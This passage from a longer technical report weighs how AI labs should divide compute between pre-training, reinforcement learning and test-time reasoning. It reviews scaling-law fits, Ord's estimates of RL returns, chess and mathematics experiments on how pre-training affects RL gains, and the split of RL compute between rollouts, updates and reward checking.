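The formula that works for pre-training did badly here. When the researchers fitted it to the same stretch of the run, it predicted a ceiling of 100%. When they started the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours, it predicted 74%. The sigmoid predicted 64.5% in both cases. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings within 1.5 percentage points of each other, so the researchers treat differences of less than 2 points as noise.

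The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer rollouts also raised it, though they slowed early progress. Other changes, such as keeping chips busy, mostly brought the model to the same ceiling sooner. Some recipes led in small runs but levelled off lower, so a lab that compares recipes only at small scale can choose the wrong one.

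Well past C_mid, the sigmoid's remaining gap to its ceiling shrinks as 1/C^B, so the marginal return falls as 1/C^(B+1). That is 1/C^2.7 in this run, compared with 1/C^1.1 for a pre-training loss with α = 0.1. If capability rose in proportion to both measures, a lab that used ten times as much compute for pre-training should use only about 2.6 times as much for RL, so RL's share would shrink as budgets grew. But this assumes the lab keeps the same recipe and the same 52,000 or so problems, and labs can change both.

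### Long runs that do not level off

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a simpler log-linear law, under which every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two RL runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, and the fitted curves were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run that used only mathematics problems stayed closer to the log-linear prediction. The run that also used programming problems levelled off, and the log-linear law overestimated its scores by a growing margin.

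One explanation for the similarity is a model in which RL makes an AI system more likely to choose strategies that work. The chance of choosing one follows an S-shaped curve over training, and a short section of that curve looks straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute. A straight line over a twofold range of compute is therefore weak evidence of what the next tenfold increase will do.

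Microsoft AI reports gains that continued for much longer. It started from a base model that had never seen examples of step-by-step reasoning and trained three specialist models: one for mathematics, science and competitive programming, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It describes log-linear improvement over many thousands of training steps, and shows the first specialist's progress on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students, and on difficult programming problems.

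The team changed almost everything that Khatri and colleagues held fixed. It raised the maximum rollout length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in stages, moved to newer base models during the climb, and improved the algorithm. It had more than 5 million problems for the mathematics and science specialist, and discarded those the model solved in fewer than 10% or more than 80% of attempts. When numerical errors made a run collapse, the team fine-tuned a fresh base model on about a million successful rollouts from earlier in the climb and continued training from there.

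We therefore can't estimate b for any single recipe from the climb. The climb does suggest that a lab avoids the ceiling by supplying harder problems, longer rollouts and better base models before the curve flattens. That takes staff time and data as well as compute, and a plot of scores against training steps doesn't show those inputs.

Such a plot can also overstate the return to compute, because each step uses more compute as rollouts get longer. If rollout length grew in proportion to the number of steps, total compute would grow as the square of the number of steps, and a tenfold increase in compute would bring only half the gain of a tenfold increase in steps.

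### Ord's estimate of the return to RL

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares RL compute with test-time compute, beginning with two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. The charts plot accuracy on AIME problems against each kind of compute over a roughly hundredfold range. A hundredfold increase in test-time compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

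At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. A later OpenAI chart of o1 and its successor o3 on another set of AIME problems is consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. Ord also found that o3, trained with about ten times as much RL, matched o1's scores using about a third of the tokens.

To compare RL with pre-training, Ord used two published estimates that increasing training compute a hundredfold improves a model about as much as increasing test-time compute a thousandfold. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before it. The table collects his estimates.

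| Improvement | Test-time compute needed | RL compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | about 3 times | 10 times |
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| One GPT generation | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

Ord estimates that labs had increased RL compute about a millionfold by November 2025, while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, he calculates that this would mean replacing every chip with five 200,000-chip data centres and using five years of the world's electricity. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL before it became too expensive to scale.

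The million in the last row is the least certain figure because it is highly sensitive to the exchange rate between training and test-time compute. *GATE* equates a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 100- to 10,000-fold increase in test-time compute. With Ord's ratio for RL, that range becomes a 10,000- to 100-million-fold increase in RL compute.

These numbers affect the best split less than they seem to. In Ord's table, pre-training needs 100 times as much compute for a gain that takes RL 1,000,000 times as much, so a is three times b and the best RL share is 25%. The *GATE* range gives 20% to 33%. Poor scaling of this kind makes progress slow even at the best split, but it doesn't mean a lab should give RL little compute.

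On the sigmoid with B = 1.7, a run needs about five times the compute to go from 20% to 80% of its total gain, but on Ord's line, OpenAI's models needed 10,000 times the compute to go from 20% to 80% on AIME. This may be because a lab's progress consists of many short S-shaped curves, each with its own problems and rollout lengths, which together form a much flatter line than any one of them. Microsoft AI's record fits this explanation, but OpenAI has not published enough about its training for anyone to check whether it applies there. AIME is also no longer a good measure of further gains, because MAI-Thinking-1 answers 97% of the 2025 problems correctly.

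### How much of the gain comes from longer reasoning

Ord argues that RL helps mostly by letting a model make good use of longer reasoning. He compared two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and the reasoning model Sonnet 3.7, which was probably developed from Sonnet 3.6. When both used about the same number of tokens, Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better. But it could use about 30 times as many tokens productively, and most of its advantage came from doing so.

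One commenter objected that Ord had measured only the steep part of the test-time curve. A model's score levels off once it has enough tokens, and RL raises the level at which that happens. The commenter asked whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by giving the pre-RL version 100 times the test-time compute. If not, RL provides abilities that no amount of extra thinking can replace. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful and said most of its benefit came from this. The commenter expected the next thousandfold increase in RL compute to bring at least as much benefit as the last one, because it would make still longer reasoning useful.

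The two agree that RL and test-time compute are complements. Ord's conversion table nevertheless treats them as substitutes with a fixed exchange rate. That is reasonable for small changes around the models he compared, but probably not for the difference between a reasoning model and a base model.

### Why RL might learn less from each unit of compute

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) suggests that RL's returns are poor partly because the model gets much less information per token than in pre-training. In pre-training, the model gets up to 16 bits from each token at first, and perhaps 3 bits once it predicts well. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, it gets at most one bit from a whole rollout. For a rollout of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in late pre-training. For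 a rollout of a million tokens, it is about 3 million times less.

A rollout gives the full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. On a task the model solves in 90% of attempts, a rollout gives about 0.47 bits on average, because the outcome is easier to predict. A lab therefore gets less information from each rollout if it wants very reliable models or trains on short, easy tasks to save tokens.

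Ord gives several reasons to treat these figures with caution. They are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall short of them with either method. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit. Much of what pre-training teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty website comment, whereas information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task.

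A commenter pointed out a more serious problem. If RL were less efficient by a constant factor, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute would shift sideways but keep its slope, so b would not change. Low information per unit of compute can explain why RL needs a lot of compute, but it can explain a low b only if that information falls as training continues.

Ord accepted the point and suggested that longer rollouts could explain part of the slope. During DeepSeek's R1 training, the average rollout grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens over roughly 8,000 steps, so compute grew with the square of the number of steps. That would halve the return to each tenfold increase in compute. The commenter agreed with this calculation and guessed that pre-training was 1.5 to 2 times as effective as RL for each tenfold increase, instead of Ord's three times. With those values, the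 best RL share is between 33% and 40%. The commenter also expected RL to improve as labs spent more on new problems, since reusing problems too often wastes compute.

Information may matter more for the breadth of what a model learns. Ord hypothesizes that RL makes models much better at the tasks labs choose, while pre-training improves thousands of skills that labs didn't target. Cheng and colleagues found some evidence for this when they trained two open models on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse. A lab that judges RL only by scores on the trained subject will overestimate b for a general-purpose model.

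### The best split between RL and test-time compute

Ord also calculated how a lab should divide growth between RL and test-time compute. Since a tenfold increase in test-time compute gives twice the gain of a tenfold increase in RL compute, he suggested that test-time compute should grow by twice as many factors of ten. For example, a lab that increased RL compute 100 times should increase test-time compute 10,000 times. RL would take an ever smaller fraction of compute. It would contribute about 20% of the total gain, because it would grow by half as many factors of ten and each would have half the effect.

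When returns are logarithmic, the best split gives each method a fixed share of spending. The ratio of 1 to 2 therefore applies to the amounts of compute, so test-time compute T should be twice RL compute R. Once a lab reaches that ratio, it should increase both by the same factor, and RL contributes a third of the gain.

Suppose a lab starts with 10 units of RL compute and 20 of test-time compute, and its budget grows from 30 units to 210. On Ord's AIME figures, a tenfold increase in RL compute adds 15 points, while a tenfold increase in test-time compute adds 30.

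| Plan | RL units | Test-time units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time compute grows by twice as many factors of ten | 30 | 180 | 35.8 points |
| Both grow by the same factor | 70 | 140 | 38.0 points |

The difference is small at first but grows. If the lab followed the first plan until RL compute had grown 100 times, RL would take only 0.5% of the budget, and the lab would miss large gains from it. Ord's ratio would be right if RL's marginal return fell as 1/R² and test-time compute's fell as 1/T. But then accuracy would level off quickly as RL compute grew, and the OpenAI charts he relies on show nearly straight lines.

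In Ord's table, a tenfold increase in compute adds 3 units of capability in pre-training, 2 at test time and 1 in RL. Applying the same method to all three uses gives best shares of a half for pre-training, a third for test-time compute and a sixth for RL. These shares rest on one benchmark and an uncertain exchange rate, so they are only rough guides.

### Test-time compute as a recurring cost

This calculation treats test-time compute as one total, but a lab uses RL compute once and test-time compute every time someone asks the model a question. If RL takes R units of compute and people use the model q times at τ units each, the total is R + qτ. Under Ord's estimates, marginal returns are equal when qτ = 2R, so total test-time compute should still be twice RL compute, and the best amount per use is 2R/q. With a fixed budget, a model that people use ten times as often should use a tenth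 as much compute each time.

More use usually brings more revenue, which can fund more RL. If each use pays for three units of compute, the best plan puts one unit toward RL and two toward thinking. Ten times as many users would then pay for ten times as much RL, which every user shares, but still only two units of thinking per use. Ord similarly says that a lab can't recover the cost of longer reasoning through volume.

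A large increase in RL can also reduce a lab's total compute use if the model is used heavily enough. On Ord's figures, ten times as much RL lets a model reach the same performance with about a third of the tokens, which saves about 68% of test-time compute. The extra RL takes nine times the original RL compute, so the lab uses less compute overall if its test-time compute would otherwise be more than about 13 times the original RL compute. When RL was 1% of pre-training, a widely used model easily exceeded this threshold. If RL already equals pre-training, the lab would have to use more than about 13 times as much compute to serve the model as it used to pre-train it.

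How much users will pay per question then limits test-time compute. Ord notes that many people pay about $20 a month, or less than a dollar a day, and thinks most would not go much beyond $10 a day. If a new generation of ability took 1,000 times the thinking per question, the price would reach nearly $1,000 a day. He therefore expects thinking time for ordinary users to rise about tenfold once, and then only as fast as compute gets cheaper, roughly threefold a year. He allows that some businesses, for example in software, might pay far more.

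The commenter who had disputed Ord's test-time curve replied that users pay for finished tasks, so if RL lets a model complete a week of work instead of an hour, customers will pay for more tokens because the result is worth far more. This seems right for professional work but not for casual questions. It implies that the best split varies between products, and that a lab selling mainly to businesses can devote a larger share of its compute to test time.

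### Beyond the compute that models saw in training

How far test-time compute can grow also depends on whether models can make use of more compute per task than they used in training. Tillman (2026) calls this ability "compute extrapolation" in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. If a model's rollouts never exceeded 100,000 tokens during RL, it will stop improving at about 100,000 tokens per question unless it has this ability, in which case it will continue to improve at a million or more. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 lacked this ability, and that labs only began to master it in the year before he wrote, perhaps only in some fields.

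He defines the training limit, N, as the compute per task below which 99% of training compute falls, so that a few unusually long tasks don't distort it. He then proposes two measures. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The slope compares the gains beyond N with the gains the earlier trend predicts, so a slope of 0.5 means half the predicted gain.

These measures help determine how a lab should split compute between RL and test-time use. If the slope is zero, test-time compute above N adds nothing, and a lab should put further compute into training, including RL on longer tasks to raise N. If the slope is 0.5, a tenfold increase in test-time compute is worth half as much beyond N. On Ord's estimates, it would then be worth the same as a tenfold increase in RL compute, and the lab should move toward an even split as it adds compute beyond that point.

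The UK's AI Security Institute tested how much extra test-time compute helps frontier models by varying their token budgets on seven benchmarks, according to The Decoder's July 2026 article *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. On software tasks, success rates rose about 25% when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Models needed more than 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of cybersecurity tasks, and the newest models still improved above 100 million. On a medical benchmark, all the models levelled off within the standard budget. Extra compute helped most where a model could check its own work, for example by running code.

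Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, as Tillman's account predicts. This doesn't prove that the newer models were extrapolating, since the labs may have trained them on longer tasks. Only the labs know how much compute their models used per task in training.

The institute also found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises steeply with the time a human expert needs for the same task. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions and a one-week task takes billions. If models could complete week-long tasks only after training on them, each rollout would take billions of tokens, and RL would quickly become too expensive. A model that extrapolates can train on hour-long tasks and then complete week-long ones. Extrapolation therefore reduces the RL compute needed for long tasks, and the lab uses the compute for a long attempt at test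 time, only when a customer wants it.

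## How pre-training changes the return to reinforcement learning

RL starts from a pre-trained model, but the basic formula adds a term for pre-training to a term for RL, which treats their returns as independent. If a better base model makes each unit of RL compute more productive, the two returns can't simply be added, and the best split changes as the budget grows.

Three studies bear directly on how pre-training changes the return to reinforcement learning (RL). Shen and colleagues trained chess models with many combinations of pre-training and RL compute. Patel and colleagues solved equations for a simplified learning system. Qi and colleagues varied each training stage of small language models in turn.

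### The chess experiment

Testing many splits on large language models would cost too much, and web text is so varied that researchers can't tell what a base model already knows about a task. Chess avoids both problems, because small models can learn to play it and software can check every move.

Shen and colleagues collected 54 billion tokens of chess games that people played on Lichess in 2022. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination and a marker for special moves such as castling. They pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, to predict the next token in these games, using up to about 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per model.

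Supervised fine-tuning used 33,000 chess puzzles. In each worked example, the model writes out several possible continuations of the game and then chooses one. RL used 62,300 puzzles, most of them easy, and a rollout earned a reward only if every move matched the solution. The test puzzles were new to the models, and the team removed any pre-training game that passed through a puzzle position.

The team ran RL on 36 combinations of model size (20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters) and amount of pre-training. They counted 10 FLOPs per parameter for each rollout token, which includes the usual 8 for generation and training and 2 for running a reference copy of the model that keeps training from moving too far from the starting point.

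### A joint law for both stages

The team summarised the 36 runs in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, D) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on the first attempt, L is the pre-training loss, and C_RL is the RL compute. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pre-training tokens, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ FLOPs.

When C_RL equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL and depends only on how good the base model is. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the logarithm of the number of pre-training tokens and, more weakly, with the logarithm of model size. When the team refitted the law with one model size left out, pre-training on ten times as many tokens raised this gain by 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

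The effects of pre-training and RL can't simply be added, because the second term multiplies RL compute by a quantity that depends on pre-training. This makes the two stages complements.

Both parts of the law fit the data fairly well. Ranking the base models by pre-training loss gave almost the same order as ranking them by score after RL. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, rose from 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs of RL to 0.99 at 10²⁰. Loss predicted scores before RL less accurately. The gain in score per tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of pre-training tokens.

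The table applies the fitted curves to three illustrative losses, on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, to show how large the interaction is. The last column uses the team's fit of pre-training loss, which has a floor of 0.412.

| Pre-training loss | Score before RL | Score after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL | Gain from RL | Pre-training compute, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6% | 14% | 8 points | 1 |
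| 0.50 | 10% | 24% | 14 points | 6 |
| 0.45 | 17% | 43% | 26 points | 170 |

Calculated from fitted curves, the same amount of RL adds three times as many points to the best base model as to the worst. This estimate is rough because the curve for the score before RL fits only moderately well.

The table also shows why pre-training's return eventually falls. From the first row to the second and from the second to the third, each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds about 13 points to the score after RL, which matches the logarithmic returns of the basic formula. As the loss nears its floor, each reduction takes so much compute that the gain drops. Going from a loss of 0.45 to 0.43 would add only about 9 points per tenfold increase.

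The gain from RL may depend on pre-training tokens because more pre-training makes RL learn faster, or because it raises the ceiling that RL approaches. Under the sigmoid law for RL, the curve is steepest halfway up, and its slope there is proportional to the distance between the starting score and the ceiling. A higher ceiling would therefore look like faster learning in a short run. The smallest models came close enough to levelling off for the team to estimate their ceilings, which ranged from 12% to 47% and were higher for models with lower pre-training loss. This supports the ceiling explanation, at least in part. The distinction matters for large budgets because RL's gains still level off when the ceiling is higher.

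### The best RL share in chess

The joint law lets a researcher predict a model's score without training it. Shen and colleagues combined the law with the 2022 formula for pre-training loss, refitted to chess, and compared about 400 ways of dividing each of 260 compute budgets.

The best RL share rose with the budget, from about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million parameters becomes the best choice to about 28% where a model with 680 million does. In the basic formula, this means a fell from 4 times b to about 2.6 times b. Ord's rough estimate for language models, which he reached by a completely different method, was that a is 3 times b.

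The best RL share changes more in the measured runs for a model of fixed size. For the model with 20 million parameters, it rises from 5% to 32%. This is probably because a lab with a fixed model size can only add more text, which doesn't reduce the part of the loss caused by the model being too small, so the return to pre-training falls quickly. A lab that can also train a larger model keeps more of that return, so its best RL share rises more slowly.

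The rise from 20% to 28% has little practical effect. Under the basic formula, a lab that kept RL at 20% when the best share was 28% would lose the equivalent of about 2% of its compute. The team also found that the predicted score barely changes for splits near the best one. But a lab that kept RL at 5% when the best share was 32% would lose the equivalent of about 31% of its compute.

These shares count FLOPs, so RL's share of GPU-hours would be higher.

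In the same calculation, the best amount of text for a given pre-training budget did not differ systematically from the amount that minimises pre-training loss. In this setting, then, a lab that plans to use a lot of RL does not need to train a smaller model on more text. It can choose the model's size by the usual rule and decide separately how much RL to add. This conflicts with a comparison by Qi and colleagues, in which a smaller model trained on more text did better after RL. But they compared only two models at one compute budget, and the larger one had little text for its size.

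All these results are for pass@1, the share of puzzles solved in one attempt. RL raised pass@16, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts, for the smallest model early on but did little for the larger ones. Spending the same compute on more pre-training often raised pass@16 further than RL did.

### What the mathematics run tested

Shen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They pre-trained it on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them mathematical web text, and saved 14 versions along the way. They then gave each version the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems.

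A version of a model saved partway through a training run can be a misleading substitute for a model from a complete run of the same length. Qi and colleagues compared a model from a complete 40-billion-token run with a version saved at 40 billion tokens during a longer run. The two scored almost the same on general benchmarks, at 49.4% and 49.1%. But after fine-tuning, the model from the complete run solved 18% of the easiest problems on a mathematics test within 16 attempts, while the saved version solved 9%. A saved version misses the end of the training schedule, when updates get smaller. To correct for this, the chess team trained each saved version on 5 billion more tokens with shrinking updates.

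The mathematics results showed the same pattern as the chess results. Versions with lower pre-training loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute grew almost linearly with the logarithm of pre-training tokens.

The run is good evidence that pre-training raises the return to RL in language models. However, it did not test the best split, and the team did not calculate a best RL share for it, so the shares of 20% to 28% come from chess alone. The run also used only one model size, so it couldn't show how size affects the return to RL, and it measured only single-attempt success on mathematics.

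### Rare rewards at the start of RL

Patel and colleagues use a simplified system to show one reason a better base model helps RL. In pre-training, a single-layer network learns from unlabelled data which directions in the data carry information. A second single-layer network then learns to make yes-or-no decisions using only those directions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects each decision separately, with labels that are sometimes wrong, whereas RL rewards a sequence only if every decision in it is right.

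If the model gets each decision right with probability p, the probability that it earns a reward for a sequence of T decisions is p^T. Without a reward, the model doesn't change. The table shows how much rarer rewards become as sequences get longer.

| Chance of getting each decision right | 6 decisions | 12 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 60% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 26% | 6.9% |
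| 90% | 53% | 28% |

When a task gives a reward only if every decision is correct, raising the chance of getting each decision right from 60% to 90% makes rewards about 11 times as frequent for 6 decisions and about 130 times as frequent for 12. If this carries over to language models, a good base model matters more for long tasks than for short ones. Real tasks are less strict, because a model can often correct its mistakes.

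Supervised fine-tuning can raise p before RL begins, using little compute. In the team's test with Olmo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning on 747 worked solutions to school mathematics problems took less than an hour on one chip, whereas an RL run took 8 hours. The models fine-tuned this way first improved faster in RL.

A lab can also make the reward easier to earn, for example by requiring only 5 correct decisions out of 10. In the equations, this makes RL learn 126 times as fast at the start. But it slows learning later, because the model increasingly earns rewards for sequences that contain mistakes.

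### The best split in the simplified system

When Patel and colleagues searched for the best way to divide a budget among the three stages, the budget constraint was

5Mα + T(ξ_SFT + ξ_RL) ≤ B

B is the total budget in the model's own units. M is the number of pre-training updates, α is the amount of pre-training data relative to the number of dimensions in the data, and T is the number of decisions in a sequence. ξ_SFT and ξ_RL measure how long supervised fine-tuning and RL last. With the paper's values of M = 1,000 and T = 6, raising α by 1 uses as much of the budget as about 830 units of fine-tuning or RL.

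In that search, RL's share was larger when more labels were wrong, and it rose and then fell as the budget grew. The equations help explain these results.

Wrong labels favour RL because they limit what supervised fine-tuning can achieve. In one version of the equations, if 20% of the labels are wrong, supervised fine-tuning can't reduce the error rate on individual decisions below about 30%, however long it lasts. With 5% wrong labels, the limit is about 14%. RL has no such limit, so it becomes more useful once the budget is large enough to get past the early period when rewards are rare.

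RL's share later falls partly because the earlier training stages limit how far RL can reduce error. The lowest error RL can reach halves when the amount of pre-training data quadruples, and more supervised fine-tuning before RL also lowers it. With a large budget, RL gets close to this limit, and improving the earlier stages becomes more valuable than extending RL.

The team also held pre-training fixed and divided only the remaining compute. A better base model raised the best RL share of that compute, as in the chess experiment. A larger remaining budget lowered the share, because more supervised fine-tuning was worthwhile. So the effect of a larger total budget on the best RL share depends on whether the extra compute goes into a better base model or into the stages after it.

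### Too much of either stage

Qi and colleagues found that extra pre-training on general text eventually stopped helping the finished model. They took base models with 1 billion parameters, trained them all further on the same mathematical text, and then applied supervised fine-tuning. With a majority vote over 16 attempts, accuracy on mathematics problems was 8% for the model pre-trained on 20 billion tokens of general text, 15% for 80 billion and 17% for 320 billion. On tasks outside mathematics, some scores fell after 160 billion tokens. RL improved the results at every amount of general pre-training but didn't prevent them from levelling off.

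The gain from RL barely depended on the amount of general text used in pre-training. RL raised accuracy on single answers by 5.9 points for the base model trained on 80 billion tokens, 4.7 points for 160 billion and 6.0 points for 320 billion. This seems to conflict with the chess results, where more pre-training made RL more productive.

The most likely explanation is the kind of pre-training text. The chess models were pre-trained on chess, and the mathematics model of Shen and colleagues was pre-trained mostly on mathematical text. When Qi and colleagues increased the amount of mathematical text instead of general text, the gain from RL did grow. Without any mathematical text, RL sometimes made majority-vote accuracy worse than supervised fine-tuning alone.

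Mathematical text also greatly improved the fine-tuned model before RL. Without it, the model solved 6% of a set of school mathematics problems. Adding 50 billion tokens of mathematical text raised this to 19%, and replacing 8 billion of those tokens with general text raised it to 21%, because the model forgot less of what it had learned earlier.

Many researchers call this extension of pre-training mid-training. *PRISM* (2026) reports its effect on six families of existing models. Mid-training added 14 to 18 points to the average score on six benchmarks, and RL then added another 8 to 12. Without mid-training, most models still scored near zero on AIME problems after RL. So a lab whose RL gives poor results may get more from training on relevant text than from more RL.

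Too much RL could also hurt performance. Qi and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell substantially after 4 passes over the RL problems. Meanwhile, correct answers made up a growing fraction of the attempts on problems the model could solve. In other runs, which used more problems instead of more passes, the model's answers grew so long at 350,000 problems that they often exceeded the maximum length, and accuracy dropped sharply.

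Supervised fine-tuning can also reduce the return to RL. RL added less after the model had made many passes over the same worked examples and largely memorised them. The best way to divide 100,000 examples between the two stages depended on the subject. Mathematics scores were highest when at least 70,000 went to supervised fine-tuning, but scores on other subjects were highest when 90,000 went to RL.

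### Whether RL adds abilities or sharpens them

The fall in pass@16 is relevant to a dispute about what RL does. One view is that RL mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. Shen and colleagues attribute this view to a 2025 paper led by Yang Yue, which reported that base models match or beat their RL-trained versions when both get many attempts. Other researchers reported that RL combines existing skills into new ones. If RL only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find, labs have to get new abilities from pre-training.

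Both views can be right for different tasks. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this with small models and artificial mathematics problems, so that they knew exactly what each model had been trained on. They pre-trained the models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied RL to problems of different difficulty. To check whether a model had the ability at all, they measured whether it solved a problem at least once in 128 attempts.

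On problems with 2 to 10 operations, RL improved the first attempt but not the result over 128 attempts, so it only sharpened abilities the model already had. On harder problems, RL added new ability, most reliably when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve. The researchers call this range the "edge of competence" and recommend choosing RL problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves.

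Pre-training also had to include a minimum amount of relevant text. In another experiment, the researchers put the same kinds of calculation in a different setting, such as a school with teachers instead of a zoo with animals. When the new setting made up 0.1% of the pre-training data or less, RL failed to improve the model's performance there. When it made up 1%, RL worked well, even on the hardest problems. This suggests that a lab needs broad pre-training but not necessarily much text on each subject.

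The chess models also showed both effects. Shen and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to every legal move before and after RL. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought a correct move with a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves more often than on easy ones. A model can therefore get better at first attempts without solving more puzzles in 16 attempts, because the wrong moves that RL strengthens offset the new solutions.

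Training before RL can reduce this problem. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes models that first trained on their own solutions, generated using up to 64 different strategies. After RL, models that had learned 16 strategies solved an average of 48.1% of problems at least once in 64 attempts across several mathematics tests, compared with 44.2% for models that went straight to RL.

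These results mean that a lab's estimate of b depends on the tasks it uses. If the base model already does the tasks well, b will be small for anything except reliability. If the tasks are far beyond the base model, it will rarely earn a reward, and b will again look small. The lab can measure what RL adds only on tasks between these extremes, and it has to choose harder ones as pre-training improves.

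### Why the studies differ on large budgets

In both the chess experiment and the simplified system, pre-training should get most of the compute at the budgets covered, and a better base model makes RL more productive. As budgets grew, the best RL share kept rising in chess, but rose and then fell in the simplified system.

One reason is that only Patel and colleagues could move compute from RL to supervised fine-tuning, which was often worthwhile at large budgets. Shen and colleagues used the same supervised fine-tuning for every model, so all compute beyond pre-training went to RL.

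The other reason is that most of the chess runs stopped before RL levelled off. The joint law has no ceiling for RL, so every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. If a model scored 43% after 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL and gained 10 points for each tenfold increase, the law would predict a score of 103% at 10²⁶. Gains from pre-training are limited in the law, because the loss can't go below its floor. Extrapolating the law therefore favours RL partly because of the formula the team chose. Running RL on the larger models until it levelled off would test this, but the team estimates it would take about ten times as much RL compute per run.

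The team also tested the law on models larger than those used to fit it. When they predicted the scores of the 680-million-parameter models from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with less than 2 points for each of the other sizes. The largest models were only 3.4 times the size of the next largest, while Microsoft AI's main pre-training run used roughly 90,000 times as much compute as the largest chess run.

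In the fitted formula, doubling the amount of chess text cuts the part of the loss due to too little text by 38%, compared with about 18% in the 2022 estimate for language. Pre-training on chess therefore gets close to its limit sooner, which would make the best share of compute for RL rise earlier than it would for a language model.

The simplified system has a ceiling for RL, but it is too simple to predict the budget at which a lab should start to reduce RL's share. It uses single-layer networks and a frozen base model, and it treats each decision in a sequence as independent of the others. The calculation also counts the same compute for a sequence in supervised fine-tuning as for one in RL, which leaves out the compute needed to generate rollouts. The task never changes, whereas a lab can give its model harder problems once the model masters the old ones.

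A frontier lab therefore can't use either study to set the share of compute it gives to RL, and has to measure the return to RL on its own models. An estimate from an old base model will probably be too low for a better one. The chess results suggest a first check that takes little compute, which is to compare the two base models' losses on text related to the RL tasks. If the new model's loss is clearly lower, the lab should expect more from the same amount of RL.

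## How compute is divided inside reinforcement learning

Once a lab has decided how much compute to give to RL, it has to choose how to divide that compute among a larger model, more rollouts, more updates to the model and better checking of the rollouts. Each use has diminishing returns.

### Rollouts, updates and reward checking

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, split RL compute into three parts:

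total = search + learning + reward checking

Reinforcement learning divides compute between search, which generates rollouts, and learning, which updates the model. Two runs with the same total compute can divide it very differently. The model learns little from the answers it finds if too much compute goes to search, and has few answers to learn from if too much goes to learning.

Researchers trained versions of the open model Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, under three fixed budgets and with two rollouts per problem. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on. Within each budget, they varied the size of the add-on, and a larger add-on meant fewer updates. The budgets allowed the 7-billion-parameter model only about a fifth as many updates as the smallest one.

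They also compared ways of checking answers. Some were simple rules, such as whether the final answer was correct. The method that took the most compute was a process reward model, a separate 7-billion-parameter model that grades the steps of the reasoning. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best runs used about 72% of their compute for learning when simple rules checked the answers, and about 44% when the process reward model did.

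This fall comes mostly from adding the checker's compute to the total. By the usual FLOP estimates, a model with 3 billion parameters uses about 6 billion FLOPs to generate a token and, with the study's allowance for LoRA, about 15 billion to train on it. Learning therefore takes 72% of the total. A checker with 7 billion parameters adds 14 billion FLOPs to read the same token, which lowers the share to 43%. Any run with this recipe would have shares close to these, whether or not it was the best run. Wilhelm and Kao warn that the lower share doesn't mean a model needs less learning when another model checks its work.

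In this calculation, a learned checker uses about 40% of the RL compute budget, more than twice as much as generating the rollouts. The best run with the process reward model solved 71.4% of 500 test questions, against 70.8% with the simplest rule, a difference smaller than the sampling error of about 2 points on each figure.

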